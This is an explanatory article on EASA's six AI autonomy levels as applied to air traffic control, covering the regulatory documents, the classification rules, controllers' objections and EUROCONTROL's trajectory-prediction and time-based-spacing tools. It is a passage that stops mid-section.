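# EASA's AI levels 1A to 3B in air traffic control: controller authority, explainability and SESAR's automation levels

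## Air traffic control tools and the EASA documents that define the AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body that drafts aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft and some ground equipment. Since 2020 it has sorted artificial intelligence in aviation into levels according to how much a system leaves to its user. The scale's six classes run from Level 1A, where a system improves the information a person sees, to Level 3B, where it decides and acts with no person involved. They apply to cockpits, drones, maintenance and airports as well as to air traffic management (ATM), the services and systems that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. In air traffic control the user is usually the controller, so what a level means in practice depends on what controllers do and how much of their job software already handles.

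### What controllers do

A controller's first duty is separation, which means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a set distance apart. SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* (2025) explains that national authorities set the minima on the basis of Doc 4444, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Two aircraft need to meet only one minimum, vertical or horizontal. Under Australia's rules, which are typical, aircraft flying on instruments in controlled airspace need 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that, except in airspace with reduced vertical minima (Airservices Australia, *separation standards*). The usual horizontal minimum under radar is 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), or 3 where the radar is good enough, according to IVAO's *IFR separation with radar*, a training page for simulated controllers on a flight-simulation network. Oceanic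 routes have their own minima. ESCIT (2024), the team that coordinates the corridor between Europe and South America, lists vertical, lateral and longitudinal ones.

Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions to climb, descend, turn or fly directly to a point. They give most clearances by voice, and the pilot reads each one back so the controller can catch mistakes. They send others as text through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC).

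A team of controllers manages each sector, or block of airspace. According to SESAR JU, the partnership that runs Europe's ATM research programme SESAR, the team usually consists of a planner and a tactical controller. The tactical controller, whom many centres call the executive, talks to the pilots. The planner looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives an example of how the two share a series of small, quick decisions. A pilot wants to climb to about 40,000 feet, but other traffic is in the way. The two controllers agree that the climb is feasible, and the executive issues the clearance after the pilot confirms that the aircraft can keep up its rate of climb. The executive then notices that the flight and one of the others will diverge further on, and asks the planner to get the next sector's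 consent to a direct route. The planner gets it, but the executive waits until the climbing aircraft is above the other one before clearing the direct route, and allows the final climb only when the aircraft is safely clear of a third.

Software already supports much of this, and medium-term conflict detection is the standard example. According to AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007), the tool calculates each aircraft's trajectory from its flight plan, its performance data and the weather, then corrects it using the aircraft's observed movements. It adds a buffer around the result and notifies the planner of any pair on conflicting paths. "What-if" functions let a controller try out a clearance on the screen before issuing it, and "what-else" functions show which alternatives would be free of conflict. SESAR researchers tested these tools together in simulations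 and in a shadow-mode trial, where the tools run alongside real operations without affecting them. SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports better situational awareness and greater separation margins, with the what-else function mattering most in dense traffic.

None of these functions needs AI. A conflict detector can run entirely on equations and rules written by engineers, and EASA's AI levels then do not apply to it, however much the controller relies on it. If the manufacturer replaces the trajectory calculation with a model trained on past flights, the tool falls within EASA's scheme, even if its screen does not change.

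In its 2023 roadmap, EASA noted that AI-enabled assistants had already entered operations and gave better trajectory prediction as its example. At a EUROCONTROL event in November 2026, companies showed delay forecasters, tools that balance flight demand against airspace capacity, and a system that transcribes radio speech to catch readback errors. Corry (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that the sessions kept controllers at the centre of decisions.

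### Ground equipment and EASA's remit

Air navigation service providers, such as DFS in Germany and ENAV in Italy, employ the controllers and run the equipment. A national authority certifies and oversees each provider. EASA's authority comes from the EU's Basic Regulation on aviation safety, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, and for a long time it reached the equipment in control centres only indirectly. This changed in September 2023, when a new framework for ground equipment took effect. Ground equipment here means the hardware and software that providers use to deliver air traffic management and air navigation services. The more risk a piece of equipment carries, the more closely EASA looks at it. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material for the certification and declaration* (2023) sorts the equipment by function:

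| Form of approval | Equipment that supports |
|---|---|
| Certificate from EASA | Communication between controllers and pilots; separation of aircraft and prevention of collisions |
| Declaration of design compliance by the manufacturer, which EASA registers | Ground-to-ground communication; navigation; surveillance |
| Statement of compliance by the service provider, or by an approved manufacturer on its behalf | Airspace management; traffic flow management; other air traffic services equipment; aeronautical information; weather services |

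A conflict-detection tool seems to belong in the first row, because controllers use it to separate aircraft. A delay forecaster for flow managers seems to belong in the third. Until 12 September 2028, providers may put even first-row equipment into operation on a statement of compliance instead of following the strict route, according to EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation*.

EASA's texts differ in legal force. The European Commission adopts the binding regulations, often from EASA's drafts. EASA itself adopts detailed specifications, which set technical requirements for equipment. It also adopts "acceptable means of compliance", which show one way to meet a rule, and guidance material, which explains the rule. Roadmaps and concept papers rank below all of these.

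### Why machine learning strains the usual assurance

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves with exposure to data. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. In supervised learning, engineers train a model on data labelled with the right answers. To predict how fast an airliner will climb, they might use records of past flights, each labelled with the climb rate that the aircraft achieved. The model computes an answer for each record, a cost function measures how far the answer is from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. Unsupervised learning uses data without labels, and the cost function indicates only whether the model has settled on a stable solution. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises in an environment,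 typically a simulator, and receives rewards or penalties for the results of its actions. Several European groups are investigating reinforcement learning for detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft.

Regulators approve conventional aviation software on the basis of development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do and split those requirements into more detailed ones until every piece of code traces to a requirement. Then they test the code against the requirements. An inspector can start from any requirement and find the lines that implement it.

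A trained model's behaviour is determined by parameters learned from data rather than by hand-written lines of code. If the flight records contain very few heavily loaded aircraft on hot days, the model may predict those climbs badly even though no written requirement is missing and no line of code is wrong. Checking the code against the requirements would not reveal this gap in the data.

EASA's roadmap also notes that although a model with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input, its response to inputs unlike its training data can be hard to predict or explain. Input changes too small for a person to notice can alter the output. EASA considers a model that keeps learning in service incompatible with current certification processes, because the software would keep changing.

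EASA's proposed remedy, set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper, the main guidance document so far, is "learning assurance". Requirements still govern the system as a whole, but for the learned part the developer has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model generalises (performs adequately on operational data it has never seen), and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA acknowledges that the methods for showing this are not mature. Ground software has a software assurance level (SWAL) from 1 to 4, with 1 for software whose failure would be most serious. For now, EASA will accept supervised models only at SWAL 3 or 4, and unsupervised models only at SWAL 4.

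### The documents and their legal weight

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020 as an initial proposal for discussion (EASA, 2020). The roadmap defined AI very broadly, as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human", but concentrated on machine learning. It introduced three general levels, which later developed into the present six classes. Roadmaps of this kind inform industry of EASA's plans and are not binding.

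Concept paper Issue 01 came out in December 2021, after a ten-week public consultation earlier that year. It covered only Level 1, systems that assist a person. EASA wanted to give applicants an early view of what it might expect from them and to set a baseline to refine for the higher levels. The guidance was voluntary, but such guidance can become binding on individual projects. In April 2022 EASA published a special condition on the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems, a set of requirements for certification projects that the existing rules do not cover. Its first use was in general aviation. By 2023 EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

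Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, took a new definition of AI from the draft EU AI Act and widened the scope to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge, and to hybrids of the two. EASA expected Level 1 applications around 2025 and Level 2 around 2035, with "virtual co-controllers" for conflict detection and resolution as the air traffic example. Level 3 would arrive in steps between 2035 and 2050. EASA described the 2035 date as a prediction from industry forecasts, not a formal target. The roadmap also planned binding rules in two steps, first a common set for all of aviation and then adaptations for each domain.

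Issue 02 replaced Issue 01 on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The 283-page issue covers Levels 1 and 2, mostly for supervised learning, and splits Level 2 into 2A and 2B. EASA says the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to it in an individual certification project. Applicants may argue for a different approach, though this would probably lengthen the discussion.

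The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, made rulemaking necessary. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA is doing this work through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and list the regulations EASA plans to amend, including those on controller licensing, service providers, the assessment of ground equipment and the organisations that design or produce that equipment.

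EASA published the first product of that task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for aviation in general. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second notice is to apply the general framework to the rules of each domain. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). Until both steps are complete, the AI levels are not binding under the regulations that govern controllers and their equipment.

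Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper foreseen under Roadmap 2.0. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. It also adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without dealing directly with an end user. This addition has already caused some confusion about the source of the levels. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) attributed a four-level scheme, including Level 0, to Roadmap 2.0, whose 2023 text has only Levels 1 to 3.

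EASA had not published a final Issue 03 by 5 December 2026. Its *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed text, and no roadmap had replaced version 2.0. Issue 02 is therefore the latest final issue that defines the six classes, and anything based on Proposed Issue 03 could still change.

### The four building blocks

In all these documents, EASA groups its requirements into four building blocks. In 2020 the middle two were learning assurance and explainability. EASA broadened both in 2023, when work on Level 2 showed that sharing tasks between a system and a person raises human factors issues that explainability alone does not cover.

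The trustworthiness analysis comes first and is a prerequisite for the other three blocks. The applicant describes the system and its intended use, classifies it by AI level, and assesses its safety, information security and ethical implications. Every application needs the full analysis, but the depth of the other three can vary with the AI level and how serious a failure would be.

AI assurance concerns how the developer built the system. It covers learning assurance, data recording for safety monitoring and accident inquiries, and the detailed explanations that engineers, authorities and investigators need.

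The human factors for AI block covers two needs. The controller needs a usable explanation of how the system reached its result, in time to act, and the controller and system need a workable way of sharing tasks. Proposed Issue 03 renames this block "human-centred design", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters.

EASA accepts that developers may never open the "black box" of a learned model far enough to meet every objective in the second and third blocks. In the AI safety risk mitigation block, it asks them to address the remaining risk.

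## The six levels and how a system is classified

EASA's scale descends from a model of automation that is older than the current wave of machine learning. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a person's handling of information into four stages. Each stage has a counterpart among the functions that a machine can perform:

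- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data
- analysing it, which in a person takes working memory and inference
- deciding, which means selecting one of several alternatives
- acting on the choice

In a control centre, radar and flight-plan systems acquire information. Predicting where two aircraft will be in eight minutes is analysis, choosing a turn over a climb is a decision, and giving the pilot the clearance is an action.

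Under the 2000 model a designer can automate each function to a different degree, from low to high, so a full description of a system needs four settings. EASA wanted a single scale, and EASA explains in Issue 02 how it got there. From HARVIS, a research project that reported in 2019, it took the distinction between automation that supports a person in performing a function and a system that performs the function automatically. It then divided the automatic cases according to how much control the end user keeps, using the words "directed", "supervised", "safeguarded" and "non-supervised". Work on Level 2 also led EASA to split that level in two, according to how much authority the end user gives up. Its table of levels reads as follows:

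| AI level | Function given to the system | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A Human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
| 1B Human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
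| 3A Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

Level 1 follows the first three functions of the 2000 model. From Level 2A upward, every level covers both deciding and acting, and the levels differ mainly in how much control the end user has over them. Some detail is lost because a single level replaces the model's separate settings for each of its four functions. For example, a tool that sorts a list of flights and a tool that extrapolates every flight path twenty minutes ahead are both Level 1A, even though they automate analysis to very different degrees.

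### The four words for control

EASA defines authority as the ability of either the end user or the AI-based system to make decisions without needing the other's approval. The table describes the end user's share of authority with four words, each of which stands for a particular set of powers.

A system's work is "directed" if the end user can actively monitor its tasks, cross-check every decision it makes and intervene in every action it takes. The end user then has full authority.

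Under "supervised" operation, the end user has partial authority but can still actively monitor the system and intervene in every action. The system takes some decisions and carries out some actions "in a relative independence". The definition no longer mentions cross-checking every decision, but it requires the end user and the system to maintain a shared awareness of the situation.

"Safeguarded" means that the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override the system for selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. EASA calls this limited authority upon alerting. The end user may then return to partial or full authority, depending on what happens and how the operation is designed.

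If operation is "non-supervised", no end user takes part in it, and so nobody is in a position to override the system.

These definitions describe what the end user can do, regardless of how often he or she does it. A controller who could cross-check every decision but is too busy to check any still has full authority in EASA's sense.

### One conflict, six tools

Waller lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic. A hypothetical conflict can show what each level would mean for a controller.

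Two airliners are at flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet, both flying at 450 knots. One is heading north and the other east, and their tracks cross. In eight minutes they will pass 3 nautical miles apart, which is less than the required minimum of 5. The northbound flight will reach the crossing point first. Both aircraft are still about 60 miles from that point, so a small correction is enough. If the eastbound flight turns right by five degrees now, it will pass behind the other with nearly 7 miles between them. Alternatively, the northbound flight can climb to flight level 370, which puts 2,000 feet between them.

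At Level 1A, a learned model predicts both flight paths, and the tool highlights the two aircraft on the radar screen with the predicted distance between them and the time left. It does not suggest a remedy. The controller checks the surrounding traffic, decides on the turn and gives the clearance by radio. Prediction falls under Level 1A because EASA includes anything that augments the information in front of the user at that level.

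The Level 1B version adds a menu beside the highlighted pair that lists the turn and the climb. The tool may have discarded other options, such as a descent, before the controller sees the menu. The controller can pick an option, change it or ignore both, and still gives the clearance by voice. A tool that displayed only the turn, for the controller to accept or amend, would also be Level 1B.

With the Level 2A tool, the controller selects the turn, and the tool sends the clearance by data link, updates the planned route and checks that the aircraft is turning. EASA also lets a 2A system make the choice itself, provided that the controller can monitor everything it does and override it.

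At Level 2B the controller and the tool divide the sector's conflicts between them and can change the division as they go. For example, while the controller is busy with a group of departures, the tool can take the crossing pair, report that it is about to turn the eastbound flight, and send the clearance without waiting for approval. If the controller knows that the turn would take the flight towards a thunderstorm to the south, he or she can tell the tool, which then switches to the climb or hands the pair back.

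The Level 3A version handles every conflict in the sector by itself. A controller, who may be responsible for several such sectors, does not follow individual pairs of aircraft. If the eastbound pilot does not answer the data link message and the predicted distance is still 3 miles with four minutes left, the tool raises an alert and the controller can take over.

At Level 3B, there is no controller to receive the alert. When the eastbound pilot does not answer, the tool has to detect the failure, instruct the northbound flight to climb instead, and have another option ready in case that fails too.

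In all six versions the eastbound aircraft could fly the same turn at the same moment, so an observer watching only the radar tracks could not tell which level of tool was in use.

### The classification rules

Before an applicant for approval chooses a row of the table, EASA asks for a list of the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, and of the goals each of them pursues with the system. Each goal has its own high-level tasks, which are clusters of tasks at the highest level of interaction between the person and the system. In EASA's cockpit example, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. For the conflict tool, the goal might be to keep the sector's traffic separated and the high-level task to resolve conflicts between pairs of aircraft.

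The applicant then has to classify the system and justify the result. This is Objective CL-01, and EASA attaches several rules to it.

EASA classifies a system by its high-level task. It warns applicants not to split the system into small functions, because functions that the end user was never meant to supervise could push the level too high. Several times a minute, for example, the Level 1A conflict tool selects which pairs of aircraft to compare, drops those that are far apart and ranks the rest. No controller watches these steps or could stop them. Taken one at a time, they look like unsupervised decisions and would put a simple highlighting tool at Level 3B. The tool is Level 1A because it only provides information to the controller.

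The applicant classifies only the AI-based system, leaving out tasks that people perform alone and tasks that belong to other systems or subsystems without machine learning. This rule is hard to apply when a product combines learned and conventional parts. For example, a learned model might predict the flight paths while conventional code selects the turn and sends it to the aircraft. If the code belongs to a separate subsystem, its tasks are excluded and the remaining tasks resemble Level 1A, even though no controller was involved in the clearance. But EASA also tells applicants to consider the full capability of the AI-based system, which can include conventional parts. An applicant who draws the system's boundary narrowly could therefore get a lower level for the same product.

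If several levels apply, the system is classified at the highest one. For example, a conflict tool may offer the controller a list of options by day and resolve conflicts together with a lone controller at night. It is then classified as Level 2B at all times, even though its daytime use does not go beyond Level 1B.

In case of doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. For example, a tool might display the five-degree turn and send it after ten seconds unless the controller presses a cancel button. One engineer might classify the tool as 2A because the controller can check every decision. Another might classify it as 2B, arguing that ten seconds in a busy sector is too short for a real check and that the tool is therefore deciding in relative independence. If they can't settle the disagreement, the tool is Level 2B. The rule also addresses the boundary problem of the learned predictor,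 at least when the applicant acknowledges doubt.

A system has one AI level, which does not change with the phase of the operation or when part of the equipment fails. EASA notes that its scheme differs in this way from a scale of automation, on which the level can change while a system is running.

A fixed level makes sense because EASA uses it as an input to the development process, where it helps determine which of the concept paper's objectives apply to the system. The software assurance level separately expresses how serious a failure would be. EASA kept the two apart in its 2025 proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training-industry article on that proposal, EASA describes a classification by level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements.

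A system's AI level does not always match the severity of its failures. If controllers have come to depend on the highlighting tool and it misses the crossing pair, the consequences could be grave, even though the tool is at the lowest of the six levels. A system that files routine messages with no one watching would rank far higher but might do little harm when it failed.

### Level 0 and other changes of wording

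Older publications use a different version of the table, with only five classes. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, a 2023 paper on drones and air taxis, lists a single Level 2, "overseen and overridable", followed by Level 3A, "overridable", and Level 3B, "non-overridable". The paper also quotes an earlier EASA definition, in which the human can "supervise" the system's operations and override it where safety requires, for example upon alerting. Issue 02 uses nearly the same definition for "safeguarded", at Level 3A, while "supervised" now describes Level 2B. EASA had already replaced the five-class table when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* reproduced it in December 2024, nine months after Issue 02 came out.

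The larger addition is Level 0. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA calls it "non-decisional information automation". AI at this level "supports automated information acquisition and analysis" but has no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making. Proposed Issue 03 uses the name "low automation", according to mefby.

Level 0 adds a separate row for systems with no end user. These systems have no natural place in the six-class scheme because classification starts from the tasks an end user performs with the system. For example, a learned model that cleans up wind measurements for a data archive supports the acquisition of information, like a Level 1A system, but it has no end user, which is the distinguishing feature of Level 3B under Issue 02.

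The new level may not cover everything that runs in the background. If the same model fed its wind estimates into the conflict tool, no controller would deal with it directly, but its output would affect which conflicts appear on the screen. A final Issue 03 would have to clarify whether that counts as a "link to decision-making".

According to mefby's summary, Proposed Issue 03 classifies systems by three criteria, applied in order: whether a person deals with the AI directly, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has been given. The summary reserves the term "human-AI teaming" for Level 2B, while Issue 02 uses it for all of Level 2. NPA 2025-07 seems to keep the broader use, since Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as preparation for "AI-based assistance" at Level 1 and "human-AI teaming" at Level 2. Issue 02 describes Level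 3 as giving the system full authority, but when EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, it described Level 3 as having an end user who is remotely present or not present at all. None of these changes moves any of the six versions of the conflict tool to a different level.

### The controllers' objection to levels

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) would prefer not to use level schemes at all. Its *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems*, guidance material published in March 2024, advises readers "not to use automation taxonomies, automation levels and definitions", and to say "technology" instead of "automation". According to IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024), the group behind the guidance met 36 times and included the federation's representatives to EASA and SESAR as well as a controller from the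 Maastricht centre.

IFATCA's main argument is that a level scheme treats people and machines as separate workers and moves functions from one to the other, when in practice new technology changes the work itself. For example, before the Level 1A conflict tool arrived, the controller scanned the screen for converging pairs of aircraft. Once the tool highlights them reliably, the controller will probably scan less and take longer to notice a pair the tool misses. EASA's table correctly shows that the controller has full formal authority both before and after the tool is introduced, but it doesn't show this change in the controller's job.

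IFATCA also objects to the top level of such scales, where there is no operator and the designers must therefore have foreseen every situation that could arise. It holds that such automation is possible only where someone fully controls the context and the inputs, and that nobody does in aviation. Designers who fall short of full automation tend to automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which the guidance calls the "left-over strategy". As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, the remaining tasks are usually the hard ones, and they fall to a person who has had little to do and whose skills may have faded. Level 3A carries this risk. The controller in the example has not been following either flight and receives the crossing pair four minutes before the aircraft meet, after the tool has failed to handle it.

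As an alternative, the federation proposes to treat the controllers, the technology and its designers as one "joint cognitive system", an idea from the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. Design and assessment would then focus on how the whole system performs, especially when something unexpected happens. The human stays in control, and technology should amplify what people can do instead of replacing them. IFATCA accepts that technology may do more than it does today. Its procedure for a new tool has four steps: establish why the project exists, identify which controller competencies it affects, analyse the mental work involved, and test. A provider applying this procedure to the highlighting tool would ask which scanning habits the highlight replaces and how a controller would discover a pair that the tool had missed.

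In this view, responsibility for the system's performance is also shared among operators, supervisors, designers and decision-makers, and only people can delegate authority to technology. Issue 02 takes the more conventional position that the end user remains accountable for the operation at Level 2.

IFATCA directed its criticism at SESAR's Levels of Automation Taxonomy and did not discuss EASA's table. Much of the criticism also applies to EASA's table, which likewise begins with functions passing from a person to a system and ends with nobody in the loop. EASA says its levels follow the order in which most of the industry plans to introduce AI, from assistance to greater autonomy. The top level is therefore a forecast of demand rather than a goal set by EASA, but it is still the point the levels lead to. The criticism applies least to Level 2B, where EASA requires a shared goal, shared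 awareness of the situation and the ability to reassign tasks in real time. These requirements are close to what IFATCA asks for, although EASA concedes that an AI system has only a representation of the situation and no awareness of it.

Pilots object for a different reason from IFATCA, which thinks the scale describes the work badly. They fear that official recognition of the higher levels will make those levels acceptable. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-making authority. It warns against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work, including air traffic control. The association's position would rule out Level 2B and everything above it on EASA's table.

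*The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), a human-computer interaction paper on the EU AI Act, defends levels of automation as a design aid. It points out that human factors specialists have worked with them for decades, and argues that they help developers and regulators distinguish systems with different effects on users, such as recommender systems and decision support systems. It also argues that levels have an advantage over risk classification because they can point designers to solutions that researchers have tested, whereas a risk class leads to documentation that the law requires. EASA claims much less for its own levels.

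EASA's classification rules answer the objection, although EASA published them a few days before the IFATCA guidance and did not write them as a reply. EASA states there that the classification is meant "merely to provide a generic and consistent reference to all aviation domains". The level helps determine how much evidence the applicant must provide, but it does not prescribe how to divide the work or authorise a system to do anything. The applicant describes the actual work in other documents, above all the concept of operations, which sets out who does what in each scenario, including scenarios in which the system performs badly. EASA also asks applicants to involve representatives of the end users in planning, design and testing.

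The criticism that the table describes joint work poorly does not apply, since EASA does not use it for that purpose. The example of the highlighting tool is a stronger objection. If the level helps determine which objectives apply, a system that changes the controller's job more than its level suggests may get too little scrutiny on human factors. This is most likely at level 1A, because the controller has full authority and the objectives are lightest. The software assurance level can only partly compensate, since it does not reflect how the tool has changed controllers' work.

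EASA has since moved some way towards the controllers' position. In its September 2026 paper, it says that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system", which would cover a highlighting tool that controllers have stopped double-checking. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask every applicant whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An authority can ask this about a Level 1A tool as well as a Level 3A one.

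## Level 1: systems that inform or advise the controller

At Level 1 the controller makes every decision, and the software affects only what they know or consider beforehand. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) separates systems that inform the user (Level 1A) from systems that help the user choose between options (Level 1B).

EASA treats a prediction as information, however hard it is to make. A tool reaches Level 1B when it offers the user something to accept or change. EASA's example is a cockpit system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot either validates or amends. In a control centre, a predicted landing time for each arrival would be Level 1A, while a proposed landing sequence that the controller can accept or rearrange would be Level 1B.

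EASA's own examples are not always this clear. One, from aircraft maintenance, is a model that predicts corrosion in different parts of an aircraft. The system could send the engineer either a weekly status report or a warning when an area passes a chosen threshold. According to EASA, this choice would "finally make the difference" between Levels 1A and 1B, although the prediction is the same in both cases. The conflict tool that highlights two aircraft when their predicted distance falls below 5 miles also warns at a threshold. The general rule puts it at Level 1A, but the reasoning about corrosion would seem to put it at 1B.

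EASA is also inconsistent about who carries out the action. It says in its overview that the end user implements all actions at Level 1, and repeats this for Level 1B in the boundary guidance. In a note just below, it allows for some automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification. This note is hard to reconcile with Level 2A, which includes systems that automatically carry out a decision made by the user.

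Issue 02 applies the guidance to two air traffic tools developed by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe.

### Climb and descent rates for trajectory prediction

As Europe's Network Manager, EUROCONTROL balances flights against the capacity of airspace and airports. It needs a 4D trajectory for every flight, which is a prediction of the aircraft's position and altitude at each moment. It calculates the trajectory when the airline files a flight plan and recalculates it if the plan changes, the flight is delayed or radar shows the aircraft deviating from the prediction. EASA roughly estimates that a normal day with 30,000 flights involves 300 million calculations.

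Climbs and descents are hard to predict because some inputs, such as the aircraft's take-off mass, are uncertain a few hours before departure, according to the project's safety case, *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021). EUROCONTROL therefore replaced the software that estimates climb and descent rates with a deep neural network trained on past flights. Curtain, the conventional program that builds the trajectory, needed changes only to request and use the network's estimates.

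The users are airline dispatchers, controllers in en-route centres and towers, local flow managers and the Network Manager's tactical team. They work with the finished trajectory and do not interact directly with the neural network. EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it only makes the climb and descent phases of the trajectory more precise and suggests no action. There are several steps between the neural network's output and any decision that a person or another machine bases on the trajectory.

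The training data cover essentially all flights in the Network Manager's area from January 2018 to September 2020, together with weather data from the UK Met Office. EUROCONTROL's engineers calculated the climb rate between successive points of each flight and smoothed out the noise in the radar data. They removed the cruise phase and "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times. They also discarded about 0.1% of the 400 million samples because their climb rates were above 1,000 feet per minute, which the engineers considered physically unrealistic. That threshold is probably a misprint, since airliners routinely climb at twice that rate.

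The network has six hidden layers, which narrow from 512 neurons to 64. The engineers kept ten of about 40 candidate inputs, including the aircraft's type and registration, the airline, the coordinates of both airports and the day of the year. The climb rate from the existing method is also an input. It had the second-largest influence on the result, after the band of flight levels, so the network seems to work partly by correcting the old estimate. Take-off mass is not an input, so the network can at best infer it from others, such as the destination, because an aircraft on a long flight carries more fuel.

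On the test data, the network's predictions scatter much less around the observed climb rates than those of the existing method. EUROCONTROL also replayed three days of traffic to measure the effect on the whole network:

| Replayed day | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

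EASA does not name the quantity that improved and refers readers to EUROCONTROL's full report. The February and August days fall within the training period, so the network had probably learned from many of the flights in those replays. The December day, the only one outside that period, showed the smallest improvement. One day is limited evidence, but it is the best indication of how the network would perform on new traffic.

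Most of the safety measures are in the conventional software around the network. Curtain has to check each prediction against set criteria, and if a prediction is unusable, it uses a standard table of aircraft performance instead. An alarm has to go off if the network takes too long to respond. Krastev points out that staff can still check whether a trajectory looks realistic.

The assessment also assumes that the network cannot give wrong rates for several flights in a row, on the grounds that testing would expose such a fault. This is a strong assumption because every flight goes through the same network. If the network handled a new aircraft type badly, it could be wrong about every aircraft of that type. EUROCONTROL had not yet tested the network on unknown aircraft types or airports, and EASA lists the network's robustness as still to be investigated.

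It is unclear whether the network ever entered service. EUROCONTROL delivered it as a software library to its flow management system, and EASA mentions its use there in an "operational context". But Krastev described the project as exploratory. The last step of the safety case, showing that the system meets its requirements, was planned to follow a future software release and a decision to go ahead. Issue 02 does not record that decision, and its account of the project still follows the objectives of the 2021 issue.

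### Time-based spacing on final approach

The second tool is much closer to the controller's decisions. An aircraft on final approach must avoid the wake turbulence of the one ahead, so controllers usually keep the two apart by a minimum distance taken from a table. In a strong headwind the following aircraft takes longer to cover the same distance, so fewer aircraft land per hour.

Suppose the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles and the follower has an airspeed of 140 knots. In still air it is about 129 seconds behind the leader. A headwind of 30 knots cuts its ground speed to 110 knots, and the gap grows to 164 seconds. Time-based separation keeps the gap at 129 seconds by letting the distance shrink to 3.9 nautical miles. In the EUROCONTROL presentation *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, Cappellazzo calculates that reducing the average gap from 100 to 90 seconds allows 40 landings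 an hour instead of 36.

Controllers need a tool for this because the right distance depends on the wind and the pair of aircraft. EUROCONTROL's design shows two marks on the radar screen behind the leading aircraft. The final target distance (FTD) is the minimum separation when the leader reaches the runway threshold. The initial target distance (ITD) applies earlier, before the leader slows from about 160 knots to its final approach speed. The follower closes in as the leader slows, which is called compression. The ITD allows for this, so a controller who spaces the pair at the ITD should end up with the FTD at the threshold. Approach and tower controllers and their supervisors use the tool.

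Conventional formulas could produce both marks, but they would need large safety buffers, which would use up some of the capacity the method is meant to gain. EUROCONTROL's COAST service therefore trains models on each airport's own flight and weather records. One model predicts how long an aircraft will take to reach the threshold from each of 80 points spaced 250 metres apart. Its inputs include the aircraft type, the airline, the runway and the wind along the approach path. Other models calculate a buffer to cover the uncertainty in that prediction.

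Issue 01, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), explains how EUROCONTROL kept the training and test data apart. An aircraft can be the follower in one pair and the leader in the next, so dividing the pairs at random could put the same flight in both sets. EUROCONTROL avoided this by assigning whole days to one set or the other. The climb-rate project chose its test data at random. If it divided individual samples rather than whole flights, points from the same climb ended up in both sets and made the test too easy.

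The tool calculates the FTD in two steps:

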